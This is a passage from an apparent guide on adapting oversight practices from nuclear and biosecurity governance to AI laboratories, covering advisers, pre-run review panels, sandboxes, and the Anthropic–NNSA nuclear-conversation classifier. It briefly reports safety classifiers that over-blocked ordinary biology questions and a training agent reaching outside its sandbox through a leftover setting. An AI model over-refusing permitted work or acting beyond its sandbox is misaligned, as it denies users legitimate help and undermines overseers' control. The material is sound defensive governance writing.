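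A 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* makes two objections to using nuclear governance as a model for AI. The first is that nuclear governance was less successful than its admirers suppose. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan still built bombs, and luck played a large part in the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis. The second objection is that AI is harder to govern, since private companies build it for profit, it reaches into almost every industry, and its components are much harder to track than nuclear material. The article also appeared in Russian in Minval Politika as *Foreign Affairs*, and Digi24 summarised it in Romanian as *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out").

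There are only nine nuclear-armed states mainly because most others weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues. The small number therefore doesn't prove that inspections work, but individual parts of the system may still have done their own tasks. In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed North Korean samples and found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Accounting had detected the problem, but governments failed to stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. Someone borrowing the practice for AI should expect it to detect problems and plan separately for how to respond.

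The second objection holds for weights and algorithms but is too broad for chips. The boundary of peaceful nuclear use was also less clear than the objection implies. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most proliferation crises centered on disagreement about where peaceful use ended, and states settled such boundaries by negotiation. If so, the lack of a natural boundary between safe and dangerous AI does not by itself rule out agreeing on one.

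Rebecca Gibbons makes a more practical criticism in War on the Rocks. American nuclear planners aim for "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody can steal them or launch them by accident. But AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. Gibbons cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that surety will be much harder to achieve for AI than for weapons. She does find the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who is unelected and faces fewer checks, can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model.

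Gibbons's objection about distribution is strong for released models but weaker for models still in training, because a laboratory has no commercial need to give outsiders access to them. She herself recommends stricter sandboxes and, if necessary, later releases. Surety may therefore be a reasonable aim before release, even if it is unattainable afterwards.

Much of the debate over the nuclear analogy is about weapons and treaties, which are remote from a research lead's decisions. Hatz found more optimism in works on domestic safety regulation, which look at how nuclear power stations and airlines manage risk. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than international frameworks. Nuclear power stations are a better model than bombs for most of what happens inside an AI laboratory, although their engineers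 have a much firmer basis for calculating the risk of failure than AI researchers do.

### Adopt, adapt or reject

A team should adopt a practice unchanged only if every condition the practice relies on in its original field also holds in AI research. The team also needs evidence that the practice itself caused the improvement in that field, rather than something else introduced at the same time. It should then run a trial in its own laboratory to confirm that the practice works with the staff and tools there.

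The two-person rule might transfer to requests to widen an agent's access. The head of research could test this by mixing ten unsafe requests in with the ordinary ones and counting how many the second approver refuses. Ten refusals would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an approver who misses a quarter of unsafe requests still has about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten. The team should also make sure that the agent cannot approve its own request through a staff member's account.

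Adapting a practice means keeping the part that works and replacing the part that doesn't. The team has to state which condition fails in AI, what will replace it, and how it will test the replacement separately, since the practice's results in its original field aren't evidence that the new part works. With chip accounting, the team can keep the count of chips but has to add a record of what the chips did. An infrastructure engineer could test that record by running an unannounced job of known size and checking whether a colleague can find it there.

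*Perspective*, a paper on lessons from cybersecurity, makes a similar suggestion for biology. Lists of known dangerous organisms offer little protection against new ones, so the paper proposes that biologists adopt security engineers' habit of assuming an intruder is already inside. The problem is clear, but the proposal is an argument and would need its own trial.

A team that rejects a practice should be able to name the condition that fails and explain why no affordable substitute exists, not just list general differences between AI and the other field. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a serious problem for a treaty that has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, but it is no reason for a laboratory to stop counting its own chips. Evidence from a similar attempt, such as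 the encryption controls, makes the case for rejection much stronger.

Whether a practice transfers also depends on what the team wants to protect. In the coding-agent project, somebody might propose guarding the 100 security tasks like plutonium, with a register and a monthly stocktake. The team should reject the stocktake because it wouldn't detect a thief who copied the files and left all 100 in place. It could keep the register if it recorded who has opened the files instead of which files are present.

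## Bringing in people who have worked in dual-use fields

To judge whether a practice from another field would work in AI research, a team has to know how it works in that field, and manuals only partly explain this. Dario Amodei said in June 2026 that AI companies could "piggyback" on the protocols drug companies use for dangerous biological material, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. A research lead can read such a protocol in an afternoon, but has to ask a practitioner, someone with experience managing risk in a dual-use or safety-critical field, which steps tired staff skip.

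Practitioners know which rules people follow under pressure. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear launch officers in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly test of their procedures. The unit would have looked excellent to anyone who read only the test records. Officers said their commanders expected perfect scores, although the pass mark was 90 per cent.

People also learn from experience which warnings matter. In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. An AI laboratory that sends its staff an alert for every odd command will have the same problem. Someone who has worked in a control room would ask early which few alerts should wake someone at night.

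Finally, specialists can tell which details of a threat are plausible. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, had earlier sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of the city. Nobody is known to have died, because the cult had a strain used in animal vaccines. It is therefore true but misleading to say that the cult had anthrax, and a microbiologist would have first asked which strain it was.

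These cases show that such knowledge exists. They don't show that an AI laboratory with practitioners on its staff has fewer accidents.

### Ways to engage them

A laboratory can hire a practitioner, borrow one from another employer for a fixed term (a secondment), pay for occasional advice, set up an advisory council or commission outside testers. The table gives rough judgements about typical arrangements, and a good contract can change most of them.

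| Form | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to stop work | Most useful stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | Plans, code and logs | Low: pay and promotion depend on the company | Months to recruit, then hours | Only if the job includes it | All, especially RL and internal use |
| Second | Nearly the same, for a fixed term | Medium: another job is waiting | Months to arrange, then hours | Seldom | Data and the design of RL |
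| Consult | Whatever the team chooses to show | Medium: the adviser may want more work | Days | None | Idea |
| Council | Summaries, at intervals | Medium to high, if members may publish | Weeks or months | None, unless its founding terms grant it | Choosing test thresholds, release |
| Commission as testers | The model or safeguard, seldom the plans | High, if they may publish | Weeks | None, unless the company agrees beforehand what counts as failure | Testing, before release |

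A consultant suits the idea stage because the questions are narrow and the answers can still change which capability the team chooses. Once the team is designing RL, the practitioner has to read the tasks and the sandbox code, so they usually need to be an employee or on secondment. Evaluators placed inside companies, whom a later section covers, have much of an employee's access but work for an outside organization.

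Consultation can also be too general to settle which safeguards a project should use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, talked to biosafety and biosecurity experts and produced a list of possible safeguards against biological misuse, from filtering training data to checking users' identities. It described the limits of each but did not recommend a combination. OpenAI likewise wrote an action plan on cybersecurity after talking to experts in government and large companies. Teams can get options this way, but someone who knows the project still has to choose among them.

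Testers give more specific answers, although less so in biology than in computing. The Irish Times reported that AI companies often use specialist firms such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio for testing. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND, an American think tank, said that nobody can test whether a person could actually build a bioweapon with a model's help. Biologists' assessments therefore rest partly on judgement, and a company should ask how the biologists reached them.

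A company can reach more specialists by offering a bounty. OpenAI offers a $50,000 bounty to vetted outsiders who try to break its biology safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

No form of engagement automatically brings the power to stop work. OpenAI (2025) says it has given that power to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. Paul Nakasone, a retired general with long experience in security who once led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore can't judge how the committee uses its power.

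### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented case of practitioners shaping an AI safeguard is a collaboration between Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later red teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

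After about a year, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations in much the same way as a spam filter labels email. It had to separate questions about nuclear weapons development from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA could not hand over classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got around this:

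1. NNSA specialists used what they had learned from red teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
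4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Anthropic announced the result on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

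These three figures are also enough to calculate the share of harmful prompts in the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must equal 5.2 per cent of that share, which is therefore about 73 per cent. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Zero false alarms in 80 attempts does not establish that the false-alarm rate is low, because a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of that result. Real traffic also contains a far smaller share of harmful conversations than the test did. Suppose ten in 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms,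 so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running, which made this a fairer test than one designed by the classifier's builders. However, Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic and did not report whether it had kept some prompts back for a final test. Such a test matters because repeated refinement can fit a classifier to the examples used to check it.

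The method looks sound, although the numbers are preliminary and come from Anthropic itself. But it took 16 months to get from the first red teaming to the announcement, and the company had released a new model within the first three. The delay mattered less because the classifier examines conversations and can be used with later models. Scarce specialists may do more good working on a safeguard that outlasts one model than assessing a model the company will soon replace.

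### A council and a national laboratory

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders on 10 December 2025. OpenAI's models had improved their scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into practice systems, from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. The council would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse, and later cover other subjects. OpenAI said it would soon give further details.

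By late October 2026, there was little public information about the council's members, meetings or advice, though it may have worked in private. OpenAI was more open about a scheme to give vetted defenders access to stronger cyber tools, which it had announced in the same post. In April 2026, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) named the first participating organisations.

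Even an active council might have missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked its council to advise on misuse by customers, but the break-in began in one of the company's own evaluations. A council's remit should therefore cover development as well as products.

Councils can also be short-lived. The British government set up an expert group on biosecurity in 2023 and renamed it in January 2025. The government's page *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* now lists the group as closed.

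In late October 2026 the same government announced a much larger project, an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Another £65 million will go to outbreak monitoring and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

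Its first task is to use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement gives it no role in reviewing AI developers' projects. It could still help developers by producing people who understand both pathogens and AI models, whom they might later hire or borrow.

Up to two thirds of the £300 million in funding comes from two companies as credits for their own products, which may make it awkward for the lab to criticise them. The lab is too new to have any results.

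### How engagement fails

Companies often ask for advice after they have fixed the design. For example, the NNSA began testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet after Anthropic had already unveiled it. Specialists who join at that stage can help monitor conversations, but they cannot influence the pretraining data. Two signs of this problem are that the first invitation to specialists comes with a launch date and that their advice changes only the documentation. The head of research can prevent it by withholding the computing budget until a practitioner has commented on the plan while at least one major design choice is still open.

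A practitioner who is brought in early may still have no authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company "may" seek outside experts to assist its internal Safety Advisory Group, which does not oblige it to consult them or follow their advice. If nobody at a laboratory can name a decision that an adviser changed, the adviser probably has no influence. The laboratory should put in writing which decisions the practitioner can block and who can overrule a block, and it should require anyone who overrules one to sign a statement of reasons. The review committees in the next section are one way to organise this.

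Classified knowledge is another difficulty, because a specialist with a security clearance may recommend a safeguard without giving reasons that the engineers can check. OpenAI accepts in the same framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The NNSA dealt with this by sharing warning signs and verdicts on examples while keeping the underlying facts secret. The company still can't tell whether the list of warning signs has gaps, so it should ask the agency to have a second cleared specialist look for them.

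Confidentiality terms can silence critics even when nothing is classified. Clear signs of this are a contract that forbids advisers to disclose that they disagreed and an adviser whose only public remarks appear in the company's announcements. The contract should list what is secret, such as customer data and unrepaired flaws, and leave advisers free to discuss the rest. It could give the company 30 days to ask for specific deletions.

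Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed that joining a company need not rule out criticising it. When he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He had not yet served on the committee, so his statement doesn't show how freely he could describe what he sees there.

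Specialists may also overrate the threat they know best. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told The Irish Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, though he considered both scientists and policymakers unprepared. Two competent biologists could therefore give a company very different advice, and too much caution can make a model less useful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model was released with safety classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. It is not publicly known whether specialists' advice contributed to the original settings.

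A team should be wary if every scenario a specialist proposes ends with a threat from their own field, or if no test result would lower their estimate of the risk. The team can ask the specialist for a probability and for the evidence that would change it, then have someone from another field rank the same threats separately.

### Three people for the coding agent

The coding-agent project could use a consultant for the tasks, a secondee for the sandboxes and a second consultant for the overnight runs.

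| Person | When | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability researcher, who finds software flaws for a living | Two days, before the research lead fixes the task list | Which of the 100 security tasks would teach the agent something that attackers can't already do with ordinary tools? Could it learn to repair a flaw from a crash report, without demonstrating an attack? Which tasks would a thief want first? |
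| An engineer from a malware laboratory, where staff run hostile programs on isolated machines | Four weeks, from the design of the sandboxes to the end of a small trial | What has escaped from your laboratory, and how? What can the package tool reach that is missing from our diagram? What would you disconnect first, and how long would it take at three in the morning? |
| A former shift supervisor from a nuclear control room | One day before RL starts, and another after the first week of logs | Who could shut down the reactor without asking? What happened to people who did so unnecessarily? Which of our alerts would your staff have learned to ignore? |

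Two of the three are security specialists and may focus on attackers, so the research lead should also ask them about accidents on the 900 ordinary tasks. The vulnerability researcher should read the security tasks on the laboratory's own machines and take no copies.

The malware engineer needs some authority, because a mistake in the sandboxes could harm strangers. The head of research could agree to start the run only after the engineer accepts the design, or after overruling the engineer's objection in writing. The shift supervisor is there too briefly for such a role but can help decide which employee may stop the run at night.

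The rule for deciding when to act can be used to estimate roughly what the secondment is worth. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the project needs a local copy of the software packages, and the engineer's advice lowers the chance that the copy is the wrong measure from 40 to 20 per cent. If a retrofit takes ten weeks, the advice saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 10, or one week on average. That isn't enough if the secondment costs as much as two weeks of the team's time. If the team also counts harm to others equivalent to 20 weeks, the saving rises to three weeks and the secondment is worthwhile.

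The team can also check the malware engineer's work. Before the review, the infrastructure engineer could add an unsafe connection to a copy of the sandbox design and tell only the head of research. If the malware engineer misses it, the team should get a second opinion before the run begins.

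## Reviewing a project before it begins

A research lead can ignore an adviser, but not a committee that must approve the project before it starts. Biologists have worked under such committees since the 1970s, and their experience is a useful guide to what advance review could do for AI.

### How biologists came to review experiments in advance

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found easier ways to join DNA from different species, and many laboratories would soon be able to make this "recombinant DNA".

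In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the risks. One kind would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and nobody is known to have broken it.

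About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium. They agreed to sort experiments by estimated risk and set a level of containment for each category. Containment could include weakened laboratory strains as well as sealed rooms. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with any containment then available. The organisers kept deliberate misuse off the agenda, so the rules that followed dealt with safety but largely ignored security.

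The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that took NIH money had to set up what are now called institutional biosafety committees. Under the current guidelines, a committee needs at least five members who together understand the technology and its hazards. At least two must have no tie to the institution beyond the committee and must represent the people who live nearby.

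Whether a committee can stop an experiment depends on the risk. Researchers may do the safest work without asking, and they only have to notify the committee when they begin slightly riskier work. Most experiments that modify a disease-causing organism need the committee's approval before they start, and the committee can refuse or require stricter containment. A few experiments also need NIH's approval, such as those that give a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to treat.

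In the years after 1976, nobody traced an outbreak to this kind of research, and NIH relaxed its rules several times as evidence accumulated that most of it was less dangerous than Berg's group had feared. The good record is therefore weak evidence that review prevented accidents, because there may have been few to prevent. It is better evidence that a field can start with strict rules and loosen them later, the sort of correctable decision Collingridge recommended. Starting with strict rules delayed some experiments by up to two years.

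### American rules on dual-use research

Advance reviews began to consider misuse much later. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped fund both projects, but serious debate about whether the results were too dangerous began only when the teams tried to publish them. In 2012 the US government introduced a policy for "dual use research of concern", which covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Separate rules for potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017.

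In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) merged these rules into one policy with two categories. Research fell into Category 1 if it met three conditions. It used an agent on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Experts would expect it to have at least one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, more resistant to treatment or harder to detect. And someone could use the results to do serious harm with little or no further work. Category 2 covered experiments likely to produce a more dangerous version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or to bring back an extinct one.

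The procedure went as follows:

1. The lead researcher compared the plan with the lists of agents and outcomes, and told the funding agency if it might match.
2. If the agency was thinking of paying for the work, a review committee at the researcher's institution checked that assessment. The committee had at least five members, and anyone who worked on the project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside.
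3. The committee and the researcher weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a mitigation plan, which covered how the team would do the work and how it would communicate the results.
4. The agency decided on Category 1 research itself. It sent Category 2 research to a panel in its parent department, made up of officials who did not report to the head of the body that might pay. Among other things, the panel asked whether a less risky method could answer the same question equally well.
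5. The experiment could begin once the agency had approved the plan. The committee then reviewed the plan at least once a year.
6. If an unexpected result brought a project into either category, the researcher had to stop and go back to the committee.

Institutions spent a year preparing for this 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order required officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. It also required them to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement took 441 days.

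The United States Government (2026) approved a new policy on 20 July 2026. It drops the earlier policy's list of agents and applies to research on any biological agent, if the research could have one of seven outcomes and could also do significant harm to society. The outcomes resemble those in the earlier policy, although a footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

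A bigger change is that reviewers can no longer approve a dangerous experiment on the grounds that its benefits justify the risk, as the 2024 policy allowed. The government now will not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous. Reviewers consider only "potential" cases, to make sure the work will stay within what is permitted.

The researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and the institution's committee write an initial analysis before they apply for funding. If the agency is interested, they then write a full assessment and mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous research. It also sets out safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory or handle materials, controls on sharing technology, and a warning to journals before the team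 submits a paper. A single federal review body then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency makes the final decision.

A researcher who finds that funded work may have become dangerous must stop at once and notify the committee and the agency within 24 hours. The researcher and the institution can lose their federal life-sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise or report the possible danger.

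So far the main effect has been a halt. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), some infectious disease experts object to the ban itself, saying that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less ready for outbreaks.

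### How well review works

Review committees have existed for a long time, but there is little evidence about how well advance review works. Nobody has compared similar laboratories with and without it, so most of what is known comes from individual failures.

Biosafety committees vary a great deal. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked institutions across the United States for their committees' minutes and reported that some committees had rarely or never met. That finding is old and comes from a campaign group, but NIH evidently still sees room for improvement. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to strengthen the committees and extend their remit to all biohazards. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the current guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they leave out experiments on dangerous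 viruses in their natural form.

Higher-level review has not been demanding either. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the federal panel set up under the 2017 rules reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The researchers may have already designed their experiments well, or the panel may have been lenient. The small number of cases is more worrying, because the panel can't correct projects it doesn't review.

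Whether a panel sees a project depends mostly on the researcher. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against risky virology, Wain-Hobson approves of putting responsibility on lead researchers because they know the work best. But lead researchers also have the most to lose from a review. In 2022 a team at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university's biosafety committee had approved the experiment, but officials at the NIH institute that supported the laboratory said neither the grant applications nor the progress reports had clearly described it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to report it.

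The 2026 policy tries to address this problem by letting the federal review body audit up to 25 per cent of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. Even if auditors checked the full 25 per cent and never missed a mistake, a wrong statement would have a 75 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and there would be about a 32 per cent chance that four wrong statements all went unnoticed. The audits may still make researchers more careful, especially with five years of funding at stake.

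The largest gap in oversight is privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover such research, apart from rules on holding and using certain listed agents. Institutions that receive federal money must now also report their privately funded high-risk work, but a company that receives no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. A legislature can close this gap. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone working with recombinant DNA there, including companies, after a board of mostly lay residents spent months studying the subject.

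Lists also miss hazards that their writers did not think of. In 2016 a Canadian team led by David Evans rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. The American policy of the time covered 15 agents, including the closely related smallpox virus but not horsepox. The 2026 policy avoids this problem by defining danger through outcomes, but people then have to judge what counts as "significant" harm. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, calls the result "a single, clear standard". Six weeks after the policy's approval, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for applying it. Combining a list with a general clause would probably work better than using either alone, since the list settles the easy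 cases quickly and the clause catches some of the cases the list misses.

These rules do little about AI. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so a laboratory may train a model to design pathogens without review under the policy, although the rules apply if someone proposes to make one of those pathogens. Scientists have started to consider the training stage. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary endorsed controls on the data used to train such models.

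### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University ethics boards leave a gap in the review of AI research. American boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. AI conferences have added ethics reviews, but only after the research is finished. Funders are better placed, because they see a plan before the work begins. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders tend to ask about public benefit on their application forms, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harm.

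In 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence required grant applicants to add a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The institute judged the science first. A panel from several disciplines then read the statements for the projects the institute wanted to fund, and either accepted them or discussed changes with the researchers. The institute released the money only after this process was complete.

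The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, according to *ESR* (2021), a paper by the people who ran the panel. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results suggest that the review was tolerable and that many researchers took it seriously. They don't show that any project became safer. "Influenced" could mean a new experimental design or an extra paragraph, and the researchers were judging their own work. They may also have wanted to please a panel they would meet again at the next round of grants. There was no comparison group of unreviewed projects, and a year is too short to see most effects on society. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026)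 points to a similar gap in earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences, which did not examine whether the reviews change research.

The Stanford panel also had an advantage that a company's panel would lack, which is that the researchers needed somebody else's money.

### A procedure for an AI laboratory

In biology, advance review depends on someone outside the project controlling something it needs, such as a grant, and on reviewers being able to tell from a plan roughly how dangerous the work will be. In an AI company, computing time can take the place of the grant. The system that allocates chips could block any large training run that lacks a signed decision from a review panel. It should count a project's total chip-hours so that a team can't avoid review by splitting one large run into many small ones.

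The other condition is only partly met, because nobody can tell from a training plan what the model will be able to do. Even in biology, where the debate is older, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds no clear and consistent boundaries around the AI capabilities that create the greatest risk. An AI panel therefore has to set more conditions on a project and reopen its decisions more often than a biosafety committee does.

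**Triggers.** A project goes to the panel if any of these is true:

- It aims at a listed ability, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, or experts would see a non-trivial chance of its producing one.
- The model will take actions during training that could reach anything outside its sandbox.
- The data or tasks would themselves help an attacker.
- A member of staff asks for a review and gives a reason.

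The research lead answers these questions in writing. The panel also checks a random quarter of the projects whose leads answered "no" throughout.

A review panel of five people is enough if it includes a security specialist, someone who understands sandboxes and someone from outside the company. None of them should work on the project or report to the head of research. The panel answers to the chief executive or the board, who can overrule it only by giving written reasons. It has ten working days to decide, because the 90 days the federal policy allows could be longer than an AI project. If the panel misses its deadline, the run stays on hold, because automatic approval would reward teams for submitting plans when the reviewers were busiest. The panel also has to explain the delay to its superiors.

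The panel can approve the project, approve it with conditions, allow a small trial whose results come back to the panel, or refuse. For every condition, the panel names the person who will check it. For riskier projects, the panel could also ask for a safety case, which the next section explains.

The panel reviews the project again if the team changes the base model, the tools, the network access or the kind of task, or wants to use the model for a new purpose. It also does so if a test score passes a preset limit, if the model does something nobody can explain, or if another laboratory reports an accident with a similar design. Whoever is on duty may pause the run, and must tell the panel within 24 hours.

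Review takes little of a team's time if the panel works quickly. Suppose it takes one week, and an undetected problem would lead to a ten-week retrofit and harm equivalent to losing another 20 weeks. The review is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 30 chance of catching such a problem in time. That chance would be much lower if the panel became a formality, so the company should tell its staff how many plans the panel has changed and look closely at the panel if the number stays at zero.

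### The coding agent goes to review

The coding-agent project meets the first three triggers because it has 100 security tasks and a package tool with an outside connection. The company's security team now sees the plan for the first time, because one of its members sits on the panel. The vulnerability researcher and the malware engineer who advised the project can answer questions but cannot vote.

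The panel separates the two kinds of task. It approves training on the 900 ordinary programming jobs on three conditions. The sandboxes must use a local copy of the software packages, the scorer must run on a machine the agent can't reach, and the plan must name the person who can stop the run at night. An engineer from another team will check all three before the chips become available.

For the security tasks, the panel asks a question from the 2024 biology policy, whether a less risky method would work equally well. The research lead doesn't yet know whether the agent could learn to repair flaws without demonstrating attacks, so the panel allows a trial. The team trains two copies of a smaller model on 60 of the tasks, in sandboxes with no outside connection. One copy has to demonstrate each flaw before repairing it, and the other gets a crash report and only has to make the repair. The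 team then tests both on the remaining 40 tasks. The panel decides in advance to allow demonstrations only if the copy trained with them makes at least six more repairs than the other.

The copy that practised attacks repairs 24 of the 40 programs, and the other copy repairs 21. The difference of three falls short of six and could easily be chance. The panel approves the security tasks without demonstrations, and the team deletes the copy that learned to attack. The research lead objects that a larger model might benefit more from demonstrations. This is a fair point, and the panel agrees to look at new evidence if the finished agent repairs programs poorly.

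Nine days into the full run, the engineer on night duty notices that the agent has downloaded a file from an address outside the local copy. She pauses the run and writes to the panel before she goes home. The cause is a setting left over from an earlier test of the package tool. The infrastructure engineer removes the setting, the engineer from the other team repeats the original check, and the panel lets the run resume after two days.

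A month later the research lead asks to start again from a stronger base model, keeping the tasks, the sandboxes and the rest of the plan the same. The request reopens the review. The panel has no evidence about how the stronger model behaves in these sandboxes, so before voting it asks the team to work out how each safeguard could fail against a more capable agent.

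## Analysing hazards and arguing that a training run is safe

The coding-agent team could answer the panel by listing every part of its system and asking what happens if that part breaks, which engineers call failure mode and effects analysis. The team would see that the monitor can crash and that the night engineer's phone can run out of battery, but it would miss accidents in which every part works.

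Thomas (2024), in teaching material on hazard analysis, explains a spacecraft accident in which the software did what its designers had specified, but the computer disabled the thrusters because it wrongly registered that the craft had landed. NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, the jolt produced a signal that the software interpreted as touchdown, and the software later shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

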